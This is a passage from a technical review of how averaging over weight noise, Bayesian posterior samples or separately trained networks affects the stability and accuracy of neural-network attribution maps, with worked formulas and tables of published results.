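$$AD(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{A(\sigma) - A_{\text{chance}}}{A(0) - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

They recommend the $\sigma$ at which this drop is about 5%. For example, their ResNet-9 classifies ten digits with 98.5% accuracy, and guessing would give 10%, so they would raise $\sigma$ until accuracy falls to about 94.1%.

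For FusionGrad, they halve both the input noise recommended for SmoothGrad and the weight noise recommended for NoiseGrad. They consider ten samples of each kind enough, which gives 100 attributions per picture. Their appendix instead fixes the input noise at 10% and adjusts the weight noise until the two together cause a 5% drop. It also suggests 25 to 50 copies for NoiseGrad alone.

NoiseGrad is slower than SmoothGrad because it draws a random number for every weight in each copy, and a network usually has far more weights than a picture has pixels. With 100 samples on a ResNet-18, Bykov and colleagues found it 7.5 times slower for plain gradients and twice as slow for Integrated Gradients, where computing the attribution itself takes up more of the time.

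### The function behind the average

With signed gradients and many copies, NoiseGrad also gives the gradient of another function. This function is the average output of the noisy networks:

$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[f(x, \theta \odot \eta)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\nabla_x f(x, \theta \odot \eta)\big] = \nabla_x \bar f(x)$$

Averaging the outputs is different from averaging the weights, which would return the original network because the factors have mean 1. With Integrated Gradients, the averaged scores add up to $\bar f(x) - \bar f(x')$ instead of $f(x) - f(x')$. Bykov and colleagues use absolute values of their maps, and if they take the absolute values before averaging, the link to $\bar f$ is lost, as it is for SmoothGrad.

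How far $\bar f$ differs from $f$ depends on the activation pattern, the list of which ReLU units are on. The input gradient of a logit is a sum over all routes $p$ from feature $i$ to the output:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_p a_p(x, \theta) \prod_{j \in p} \theta_j$$

Here $a_p$ is 1 if every unit on the route is on and 0 otherwise. A route passes through each layer at most once, so no weight appears twice in the same product. The gradient and the logit are therefore linear in each weight taken separately, as long as the activation pattern stays fixed.

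NoiseGrad multiplies each product by a random factor for each of its weights. The factors are independent and have mean 1, so their product also has mean 1, and the expected contribution of every route is unchanged. For any $\sigma$, weight noise can therefore change the expected gradient only through $a_p$, by switching units on or off.

The argument covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units, provided the attribution is for a logit. It fails for probabilities and for attention layers because both use softmax, which is not piecewise linear. It also fails if a network uses the same weight in several successive layers, because a weight that appears twice on a route contributes a factor of $\eta_j^2$, whose mean is $1 + \sigma^2$ rather than 1.

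If the noise switches no unit on or off, NoiseGrad gives the plain gradient plus sampling error. In the two-weight network $f(x) = v \cdot w \cdot x$ with $v = w = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the attribution of a single noisy copy has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.29. The standard deviation falls to 0.09 for the average of ten copies and to 0.04 for the average of 50. A single calculation of the plain gradient gives exactly 1.

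Switching is common at the noise levels that Bykov and colleagues use. Suppose each unit sums many terms of random sign, so that the total input is roughly Gaussian across units. Noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ in the incoming weights then reverses the sign of the total in about $\arctan(0.2)/\pi$, or 6%, of cases. The share is probably higher in later layers, because noise in earlier layers also changes their inputs.

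The earlier example $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - b)$ shows how switching smooths the gradient. With $b = 1$, the plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes 1. With noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ in $b$, the expected gradient is the probability that the noisy threshold lies below $x$, which rises gradually with $x$. Moving $x$ from 0.99 to 1.01 then changes the attribution from 0.48 to 0.52. SmoothGrad with $s = 0.2$ gives the same numbers, because $f$ depends only on $x - b$.

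In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) treat all three methods as estimating a smoothed gradient by random sampling. They show that the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, and that the noise distribution determines what the average converges to. More samples therefore make a map more repeatable but can't correct for a badly chosen $\sigma$.

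### Noise in the first layer and noise in the input

The threshold example has one unit, so it doesn't show some differences between the two kinds of noise. In a wider network, unit $k$ of the first layer receives $\sum_i w_{ki} x_i$. The table compares how each kind of noise affects this sum.

| | Input noise | First-layer weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the sum | $s \sum_i w_{ki}\, \xi_i$ | $\sigma \sum_i w_{ki}\, x_i\, \varepsilon_{ki}$ |
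| Variance | $s^2 \sum_i w_{ki}^2$ | $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_{ki}^2 x_i^2$ |
| Random draws | One per feature, shared by all units | One per feature and unit |

Weight noise affects a unit's sum in proportion to each feature's value. For a unit with weights $(1, 1)$ and input $(2, 0)$, weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.4, all of it from the first feature. Input noise of the same size gives 0.28, with half of the variance from each feature. Under weight noise, pixels with a value of zero add no noise in the first layer, and which pixels are zero depends on how the developer scaled the images.

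Input noise also gives every unit the same noisy picture, whereas weight noise in effect gives each unit $k$ its own version, in which feature $i$ has the value $x_i(1 + \sigma\varepsilon_{ki})$. Ma and Ying's proof, discussed earlier, turned a change in the input into a change in the first layer's weights that must be coordinated across all the units. Independent noise would almost never produce such a change.

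A convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole image, so weight noise changes the pattern that the filter detects in the same way at every position. For example, an edge detector might become slightly better at detecting edges at a different angle. Input noise instead makes the image grainy and can push pixels out of range, which *AdaptGrad* criticizes. NoiseGrad avoids this problem because it leaves the image unchanged, though it can produce unusual values in the hidden layers.

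Backpropagation uses the weights, so noise in them also changes the gradient directly. SmoothGrad adds noise to the input instead, which leaves a ReLU network's gradient exactly the same until a unit switches. Bykov and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that separates two classes of points in a plane. Where the plain gradient is constant, SmoothGrad's attributions are constant too, while NoiseGrad's all differ slightly.

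### The accuracy rule and flatness

Under the 5% rule, the amount of smoothing depends on how well a network tolerates weight noise. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore get very different values of $\sigma$, and the more tolerant one gets more smoothing.

Suppose the rule gives $\sigma = 0.1$ for one network and $\sigma = 0.3$ for another, and both contain the threshold unit above with $b = 1$. Moving the input from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the unit's averaged gradient by 0.08 in the first network and by 0.03 in the second. The second network's attributions appear three times as steady, even though the unit is the same and its plain gradient jumps by the same amount in both networks.

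In a test of the flatness hypothesis that uses NoiseGrad, a network trained with SAM may have steadier maps than an ordinary one either because its gradients are steadier or because the rule for choosing $\sigma$ led to more smoothing. A fair comparison would report $\sigma$ for each network, repeat the test with the same $\sigma$ for both, and include the plain gradients.

Accuracy under multiplicative noise differs from the flatness of the loss and is in some ways a better-behaved measure, because it stays the same when the layers are rescaled or when all the final layer's weights and biases are enlarged by the same factor. However, accuracy changes only when predicted labels change, so a network can keep its accuracy while its logits and their gradients change considerably.

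### Results on digits over photographs

Bykov and colleagues tested the methods mainly on pictures they made by pasting handwritten digits onto photographs from CIFAR-10. The photographs were unrelated to the digits, so the background was no help in identifying the digit. The table gives averages for a ResNet-9 on 256 test pictures, with absolute gradients as the underlying attribution.

| Method | Localization | Faithfulness | Robustness score (lower is better) | Sparseness |
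|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Localization is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall in a box around the digit. The box covers a quarter of the picture, so a random map would score about 0.25. Most of the improvement came from averaging itself, and it made little difference whether the noise was added to the inputs or the weights.

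To measure faithfulness, Bykov and colleagues blacked out random sets of 32 pixels and correlated the fall in the network's output with the total attribution of those pixels. FusionGrad improves on the plain gradient by 0.029, while the faithfulness scores of individual pictures have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Bykov and colleagues found FusionGrad significantly better than SmoothGrad or NoiseGrad alone, but one can infer little about the map for any one picture from a difference of this size.

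The robustness score improved most, by a factor of 3.4 for NoiseGrad and 5 for FusionGrad. This score is the largest change in the map across ten small random changes to each picture, so it measures robustness to changes in the input, not the weights. It uses the length of the change in the map without dividing by the length of the map itself. Averaging signed gradients shrinks a map wherever the copies disagree, which can lower (improve) the score even if the map's direction is no steadier.

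The ranking was less clear with other attribution methods and datasets. The next table gives the robustness scores.

| Dataset and attribution | No averaging | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Integrated Gradients | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Digits, GradientSHAP | 0.197 | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| ImageNet, plain gradient | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
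| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, GradientSHAP | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

GradientSHAP averages gradients over noisy inputs and several baselines, so it already contains some smoothing. SmoothGrad made GradientSHAP steadier on ImageNet than NoiseGrad did. FusionGrad raised the faithfulness of plain gradients on ImageNet from 0.021 to 0.041, but both figures are close to zero. The published faithfulness figures for Integrated Gradients on ImageNet match those on the digits to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.

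Bykov and colleagues also tested six architectures on the digit pictures, measuring how well the scores separated digit from background. On each architecture, either NoiseGrad or FusionGrad did best. SmoothGrad did slightly worse than no averaging on VGG16 (0.963 against 0.967), and FusionGrad did slightly worse than NoiseGrad on VGG16 and ResNet-50.

### Weight stability of the averaged map

NoiseGrad perturbs the weights to compute an attribution map, but the map can still change when the network is updated. In the two-weight network, the expected NoiseGrad attribution is $vw$, the same as the plain gradient. If fine-tuning changes $v$ from 1 to 1.5 while $w$ stays at 1, both attributions rise from 1 to 1.5.

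The threshold unit gives the opposite result. At $x = 1$, raising $b$ from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the plain gradient from 1 to 0, but changes the NoiseGrad attribution with $\sigma = 0.2$ only from 0.52 to 0.48. NoiseGrad should therefore reduce the changes in attribution caused by units switching on or off, but not those caused by smooth changes in the weights along active routes. Experiments would have to show which kind of change dominates in a large network, and the answer probably depends on the size of the update.

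A direct test would compare NoiseGrad maps before and after fine-tuning or quantization, using the same $\sigma$ and the same random factors both times. Choosing $\sigma$ again by the accuracy rule would change the amount of smoothing, and drawing new random factors would add sampling error to the measured change.

In a different experiment, Bykov and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones. The maps changed, as they should, but the correlation between old and new maps was slightly higher for NoiseGrad and FusionGrad than for SmoothGrad. Bykov and colleagues attribute this difference to the multiplicative noise.

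### Decision boundaries as an explanation

To explain why the methods work, Bykov and colleagues point out that input noise of 10–20%, the level at which SmoothGrad performs best, is large enough to move many pictures across a decision boundary and reduce accuracy. They infer that SmoothGrad picks up a strong signal from the boundary, where they expect the function to be steepest. Weight noise would have a similar effect by moving the boundary towards the picture. They give the same reason for the 5% rule, since a fall in accuracy means that some boundaries have moved past some pictures.

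Their main evidence is that the separation of digit from background generally improved as weight noise increased, until accuracy had dropped by about 5%, and then got worse. But smoothing alone would produce the same curve. More noise switches more units and averages out more of the jumps, until the noisy networks no longer work and their gradients stop being informative.

The boundary explanation also depends on which output the attribution explains. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at the boundary but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. Suppose ten noisy copies have logit gradients of the same length, and nine have $p = 0.99$ while one has $p = 0.5$. The copy at the boundary then supplies 74% of the total weight in the average. Copies near the boundary would therefore dominate the map, as Bykov and colleagues suggest.

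The gradient of a logit has no such factor. In a linear model, it is the same everywhere, including at the boundary. The networks in these experiments end in a linear layer, so their outputs are logits, and the formula does not amplify the gradients of copies whose boundary is near the picture. A trained network might still have steeper logits near the boundary, but that would have to be measured.

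Boundary crossings are also fairly rare under the 5% rule. At an accuracy of 94.1%, fewer than one in ten copies misclassifies a given picture on average. The explanation could still be right, because copies can come close to the boundary without crossing it. Sorting the noisy copies by the gap between their two highest logits and averaging each group separately could test this. If the explanation is right, the copies with small gaps should have larger gradients and give better maps than the same number of copies with large gaps.

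### Later tests and variants

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on three larger networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Their localization score is the share of the five highest-scoring points that fall inside the box around the object.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.709 | 0.699 | 0.691 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet | 0.572 | 0.664 | 0.600 | 0.694 |
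| Inception | 0.761 | 0.749 | 0.766 | – |

NoiseGrad did slightly better than the plain gradient on two networks and worse on the third. The published averages, 0.686 for NoiseGrad and 0.641 for the plain gradient, suggest a larger gain, but the plain gradient's figure matches its average over VGG16 and MobileNet alone. Its average over all three networks is 0.681. Zhou and colleagues did not set the weight noise by the 5% rule, so this is not an exact replication, and a larger or smaller $\sigma$ might have done better.

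Changing the shape of the noise made little difference. With four alternatives to the Gaussian, NoiseGrad's average localization was between 0.687 and 0.695.

FusionGrad has no score for Inception because it produced too many invalid gradients. Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to noise in the higher layers of deep networks and advise against using FusionGrad on large models. The methods that perturb weights were also slow, averaging three to four minutes per picture.

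NoiseGrad uses the same $\sigma$ for every layer, and Bykov and colleagues suggested varying it as future work. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, do this for a different purpose. They perturb the weights of layer $\ell$ as

$$\tilde\theta_\ell = \theta_\ell + \alpha\, \sigma_\ell\, u(x)\, \varepsilon_\ell$$

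where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, and $\varepsilon_\ell$ is standard Gaussian noise. The factor $u(x)$ grows with the distance between the input's features and the centre of the training data. They argue that uniform noise could disturb early layers too much and later layers too little.

Scaling the noise by $\sigma_\ell$ protects the method from layer rescaling, as multiplicative noise does. But every weight within a layer gets noise of the same size, so weights near zero change proportionally far more than under NoiseGrad.

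Gupta and colleagues use the noisy copies to compute a confidence score instead of averaging attribution maps. They measure the size of each layer's gradients across the copies and treat values unlike those of the training data as a sign of uncertainty. The resulting score is one of four criteria for choosing the image regions that make up the explanation. Averaging attributions with the same noise would smooth unusual images more than typical ones, so comparing stability between the two groups would have the same flaw as comparing it between networks with different values of $\sigma$.

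## Averaging over posterior samples and separately trained networks

NoiseGrad applies the same relative noise to every weight, regardless of how precisely the training data determine that weight. A Bayesian neural network varies the weights more where the data constrain them less, so the noise is largest in the directions where the loss is flattest. In practice, both methods usually stay near one minimum. Averaging attributions over networks trained from different seeds also reduces the variation caused by differences between minima, but it requires a full training run for every network.

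### A posterior over the weights

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights. Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over settings, known as the posterior. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ describes how plausible the weights are before any data arrive, and $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the training labels. The usual losses are negative logarithms of such probabilities. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the posterior is therefore proportional to

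$$\exp\!\left(-L_{\text{tot}}(\theta) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{tot}}$ is the loss summed over the training examples, and the prior precision $\lambda$ is the inverse of the prior's variance. The second term is the weight decay penalty, so ordinary training with weight decay searches for the peak of the posterior.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature there:

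$$\Sigma = (H_{\text{tot}} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The posterior variance along an eigenvector $u_k$ with curvature $h_k$ is $1/(h_k + \lambda)$. It is small in steep directions, because even a small step there makes the network fit the data badly, while in flat directions only the prior limits it.

A small weight change $\varepsilon$ moves the score of feature $i$ by $m_i \cdot \varepsilon$, where $m_i$ is row $i$ of the mixed derivative. The parts of $\varepsilon$ along different eigenvectors are independent, so their variances add up:

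$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) \approx \sum_k \frac{(m_i \cdot u_k)^2}{h_k + \lambda}$$

Noise of a fixed size would instead multiply every squared component by $\sigma^2$, and the curvature would not appear in the formula.

### Flat directions and uncertain attributions

In the model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with one training example at $x = 1$, the attribution is $w$. It depends equally on the steep direction $(1, 1)$ and the flat direction $(1, -1)$. The table lists each direction's contribution to the variance of $w$.

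| Direction | Curvature | Squared component | Fixed noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Posterior, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| Total | | | 0.01 | 5.2 |

The posterior for $w$ has a mean of 0.476 and a standard deviation of 2.3, with over 95% of the variance coming from the flat direction. About 42% of posterior samples therefore give the feature a negative score, although ordinary training with the matching weight decay would return 0.476 every time.

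More data helps if it makes the loss steeper along the flat direction. A second training example at $x = 1.1$ lowers the variance of $w$ only to 4.8, whereas one at $x = -1$ lowers it to 0.48.

The two-weight network $f(x) = v \cdot w \cdot x$ gives a different contrast. Its mixed derivative lies entirely along the steep direction, and its squared length equals the trace $T$ of the Hessian, so the formula gives a variance of $T/(T + \lambda)$. Under fixed noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, the attribution's variance was 0.02 at the flat minimum $v = w = 1$ and 1.0 at the sharp minimum $v = 10$, $w = 0.1$. With posterior noise and $\lambda = 0.1$, the two variances are 0.95 and 1.0. The flatter network loses almost all its advantage because its weights receive more noise. (The prior would also pull the second network towards balance, so its weights are not a true peak of the posterior.)

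These two variances are valid only for small steps, and Laplace noise can produce larger ones. At $v = w = 1$, a step of one standard deviation along the flat direction has length 3.2 and leads to about $v = 3.24$, $w = -1.24$. Under the Laplace approximation, this network fits perfectly, but its actual output at $x = 1$ is −4 instead of 1 because the loss is flat only close to the minimum.

A large network's Hessian is also too big to invert, so many versions of the method keep only its diagonal or some of its blocks. In the $w \cdot x + b$ example, the diagonal version gives $w$ a variance of 0.91 instead of 5.2, because it leaves out how $w$ and $b$ can compensate for each other. These simplified Laplace approximations can therefore miss the directions in weight space that make an attribution uncertain.

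### Average, union and intersection maps

Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, proposed drawing weights from an approximate posterior, computing an attribution map for each draw, and taking a percentile of the scores at each pixel. A pixel that is positive in the 5th-percentile map is positive in about 95% of the sampled maps. The method also works for conventionally trained networks, using either a Laplace approximation or dropout left on after training to sample the weights.

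They used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer according to how much each unit contributed. In a picture that a network classified as a castle, the standard map also gave a positive score to a lamppost, but the 5th-percentile map did not. In a test on 300 ImageNet pictures, they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the score for the correct class fell. The 5th-percentile maps identified the most important pixels better than standard LRP. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the median map behaved much like the standard one, so the improvement came from using a low percentile rather than a typical sample.

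In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) call the 5th-percentile map the intersection and the 95th-percentile map the union. They compared both with the average map on 10,000 test pictures of digits pasted over photographs, using 100 maps per picture. The maps came from 100 separately trained networks, a Laplace approximation or dropout.

The table gives two scores. The AUC is the probability that a random digit pixel ranks above a random background pixel, so 0.5 is chance. The share is the proportion of the positive attribution that falls on the digit.

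| Map | Separate networks: AUC | Share | Laplace: AUC | Share | Dropout: AUC | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with the mean weights | – | – | 0.54 | 85% | 0.53 | 92% |
| Average | 0.50 | 94% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.51 | 91% |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 100% | 0.15 | 78% | 0.17 | 99% |
| Union | 0.88 | 77% | 0.86 | 70% | 0.86 | 87% |

With Laplace or dropout, averaging did not improve localization over a single network. The union map had the best AUC, but this probably reflects disagreement between the samples. For example, suppose a digit pixel and a background pixel both have normally distributed scores with mean 0 across samples, but the standard deviation is 1 for the digit pixel and 0.1 for the background pixel. The 95th percentiles are 1.64 and 0.16, so the union ranks the digit pixel higher. The 5th percentiles are −1.64 and −0.16, so the intersection ranks it lower, and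 the averages are equal. The table's AUC values follow this pattern, which suggests that many digit pixels counted for the prediction in some samples and against it in others.

With Laplace, the intersection's share is 78% and its standard deviation is 41 percentage points. The spread would be this large if about a fifth of the maps scored zero, perhaps because they had no pixel that was positive in 95% of the samples.

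On lung-tissue images, the union was also better at locating cancer cells, with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the average and 0.65 for a single network. The standard deviation across images was about 0.17.

Intersection maps can help distinguish a fault shared across networks from noise in a single map. In a dataset where many horse pictures carried a watermark, the watermark kept a high score in the 5th-percentile map, so nearly all the sampled networks relied on it. Averaging maps can hide distinct patterns. For one picture of trousers, Bykov and colleagues grouped the maps from a dropout network into seven clusters that differed in which regions were important.

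### Bayesian explanations under attack

Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021) argue in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* that averaging over a posterior makes explanations more robust to changes in the input. Realistic images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. The training data determine how a network's output changes along this surface but not away from it. A single network can therefore have large gradients in directions irrelevant to the task, and an attacker can exploit them.

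They prove that these off-surface gradients average to zero over the posterior. For every network that fits the data, another fits equally well and has the opposite off-surface gradient. If the prior favours neither network, the two gradients cancel. The proof assumes infinite data, an infinitely wide network, complete training and an uninformative prior.

Averaging can be slow to cancel random variation in the weights, as a linear model with two features shows. Suppose $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and the second feature is always zero in the data. The loss is flat in $w_2$, so ordinary training without weight decay leaves that weight at its starting value. Under a posterior with $\lambda = 0.1$, $w_2$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 3.2. The average of 100 samples still has a standard deviation of 0.32. Halving $\lambda$, which makes the prior less informative, doubles the number of samples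 needed for the same precision.

Carbone and colleagues tested 500 images from each of several datasets, using up to 100 posterior samples. They measured the share of an LRP map's top pixels that stayed in the top group after an attack. In one example on handwritten digits, the attack changed neither network's prediction, but the ordinary network kept 46% of its top pixels and the Bayesian network kept 68%. The top group here was 30% of all pixels, so unrelated maps would share about 30% of their top pixels by chance, or more if the same blank pixels always score zero.

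The advantage appeared with several attacks and versions of LRP, and Bayesian networks also did better than adversarially trained ones. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was modest, which Carbone and colleagues attribute to the dataset being complex and too small to meet the theorem's conditions. They did not try ImageNet because Bayesian training would have required too much computation. These experiments tested robustness to input changes, so they do not show that a Bayesian explanation would remain stable after retraining.

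### Networks trained from different seeds

Black and colleagues also tested averaging on seven datasets, including German Credit. They drew groups of 5, 10, 15 and 20 networks from a pool of 500 for each of the five tabular datasets and 200 for each of the two image datasets. The average correlation between two single networks' attributions for the same input ranged from 0.28 on German Credit to 0.93 on Adult. Even with the same seed, removing one training example reduced the correlation to 0.60 on German Credit.

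They also introduced selective ensembles, which give no prediction for an input unless a statistical test shows that the leading class is unlikely to have beaten the runner-up by chance. At the usual 5% level, five networks can never pass this test, because a unanimous vote would arise by chance in 6.25% of cases. Ten networks must vote at least nine to one. With 20 networks, the ensembles gave no prediction for 16.5% of German Credit applicants and between 1.4% and 3.6% of inputs on the other datasets. In the experiments, whenever two selective ensembles both gave a prediction for an input, the predictions matched.

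The statistical guarantee covers the predicted class but not the attribution. Black and colleagues averaged the ensemble members' gradients for the class that won the vote, which made attributions more similar between ensembles. Abstaining increased the similarity further on German Credit, where it removed many unstable cases.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured the same problem on photographs. They trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the attribution at every pixel. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the length of the mean map divided by the length of the map of standard deviations. For plain gradients, this ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59, so the part that varied with training was about twice as large as the part the networks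 shared.

In a further comparison, the ratio was 0.69 for networks with different starting weights and 0.83 for networks that shared their starting weights but differed in other random choices. The random order of the training examples therefore also changes the maps. In small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, the ratio rose with width, fell with depth, and dropped sharply when Woerl and colleagues added ReLU units or max-pooling.

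The optimizer may also affect the ratio. ResNet-18 had a ratio of 0.59 when trained with Adam and a fast learning-rate schedule, and 0.79 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The SGD networks were slightly less accurate, and Woerl and colleagues did not measure the flatness of either group, so this difference is weak evidence for or against the flatness hypothesis.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness more systematically. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy. The researchers trained groups of 100 networks in which only one source varied (the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout pattern), plus a group in which all three varied. They then compared attributions only between networks of similar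 accuracy that predicted the same class.

On three tabular datasets, networks trained from different starting weights generally had the least overlap in their most important features, and varying everything gave similar results. Changing only the data order or dropout gave more consistent attributions. The differences were smaller for ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance overlap may be higher on images because the top 10% contains more features, but two random rankings share 10% of their top 10% on average, regardless of the number of features. The architecture and dataset changed together, so the cause of the smaller differences remains unclear. All the groups with fixed starting weights used the same seed for them, and another seed might have given different results.

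Coarser explanations can be more reproducible. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares four seeds of each network it studies, all of which plan delivery routes. The most important location matched in only about half the comparisons, while the most important family of features matched in 95–99% for one type of network but only about 63% for some others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also finds that correlations calculated over image regions are stable across seeds even though individual attribution maps vary.

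### The expected gain from averaging

A simple formula predicts how much averaging should help. Scale every map to have variance 1, and suppose that maps from any two separately trained networks have correlation $\rho$. The average of $M$ maps has variance

$$\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}$$

The covariance between two averages with no networks in common is still $\rho$, because every map in one has covariance $\rho$ with every map in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the averages:

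$$\rho_M = \frac{M\rho}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho = 0.2$, the correlation between two averages is 0.71 with 10 maps in each and 0.93 with 50. If single maps are uncorrelated, their averages are too, however many maps they include. Psychologists use the same formula to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions.

The next table applies it to the correlations that Black and colleagues measured. The last two columns are predictions.

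| Dataset | Different inputs, same network | Same input, one training example removed | Same input, new seed | Averages of 5 | Averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Seizure detection | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Adult | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

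Black and colleagues report that agreement on key measures doubled, on average, when they averaged networks. The formula predicts gains of at least that size on German Credit and seizure detection, while agreement on Adult has almost no room to improve. They describe similarity as rising linearly with the number of networks, but the formula predicts that on German Credit, going from one network to five adds 0.38 to the correlation, and going from 15 to 20 adds only 0.03.

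Some of their measured gain may also come from explaining the majority class in every member of the ensemble. Two single networks that predict different classes for an applicant tend to have opposite attributions, as the quantized two-class networks did.

Woerl and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratios lead to the same formula. If each map is a shared signal plus independent noise, with signal-to-noise ratio $s$, two single maps have a similarity of about $s^2/(1 + s^2)$. Averaging the maps of $M$ networks multiplies $s$ by $\sqrt{M}$, so Woerl and colleagues predict a 5.5-fold improvement from 30 networks and 7-fold from 50. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on Imagenette, converted with this formula.

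| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Similarity of two single maps | Networks needed for a similarity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 | 26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 | 19 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 | 20 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 | 61 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 1.17 | 0.58 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 | 2 |

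Grad-CAM's high score partly reflects its low resolution, since a coarse map can't show disagreement about fine details. LIME and SHAP use random sampling, so some of their noise may come from the sampling rather than the networks.

### Features that never settle into an order

A high correlation between averaged maps doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Two features with nearly equal average scores can keep changing places even when the rest of the map hardly moves. Suppose the gap between their scores has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across networks. The average over $M$ networks then puts them in the wrong order with a probability of about $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reducing this to 5% requires

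$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

which is the ensemble size that Caraker and colleagues recommend. If the mean gap is half its standard deviation, 11 networks are enough. If it is a tenth, the number rises to 271. If the true gap is zero, no number is enough, and the honest report is a tie.

Such near-ties are common when features carry the same information, because a model can use either one. Most of Caraker and colleagues' evidence comes from decision trees, but the argument applies to any model. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, the main reason given to 43% of rejected loan applicants depended on which of 25 models was used to explain the decision. Averaging over 25 tree models removed the instability for a pair of German Credit features whose order had flipped 40% of the time. On Taiwanese credit data, the order of two monthly bill amounts still flipped 16%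 of the time after averaging over 25 models.

Correlation alone does not cause the problem. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in data from the lender Lending Club, where some features were strongly correlated but clearly differed in importance.

### Noisy copies and new networks

Noise around one minimum can't remove the differences between minima. Divide the variance of an attribution map into three parts: $V$, the pattern that all networks share; $B$, the part that differs between minima; and $W$, the local fluctuations that noise around one minimum can average out. If two developers start from different seeds and each average $K$ noisy copies of one network, the correlation between their maps is

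$$\frac{V}{V + B + W/K}$$

With $V = 1$, $B = 3$ and $W = 1$, single maps have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging 100 noisy copies raises this only to 0.25, because it doesn't reduce $B$. Averaging ten separately trained networks reduces both $B$ and $W$ by a factor of ten and raises the correlation to 0.71. Flatness may reduce $W$, but the curvature at one minimum doesn't determine $B$.

The SmoothGrad row in the last table fits this account. Adding input noise to Integrated Gradients left the signal-to-noise ratio at about 0.7, so the maps looked smoother but were no more consistent between networks. However, SmoothGrad perturbs the input rather than the weights. A direct test of weight noise would compare NoiseGrad maps across seeds.

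A Laplace approximation, like any other single Gaussian centred on one trained network, has the same limitation. In principle, the full posterior covers every minimum. Separate training runs sample it roughly, because they reach each minimum as often as training finds it, not in proportion to its posterior probability.

The choice of starting weights matters for the same reason. Ten networks that share their starting weights may give more similar maps than ten that don't, but their average keeps whatever pattern those starting weights caused. A developer who used different starting weights would then get a different average.

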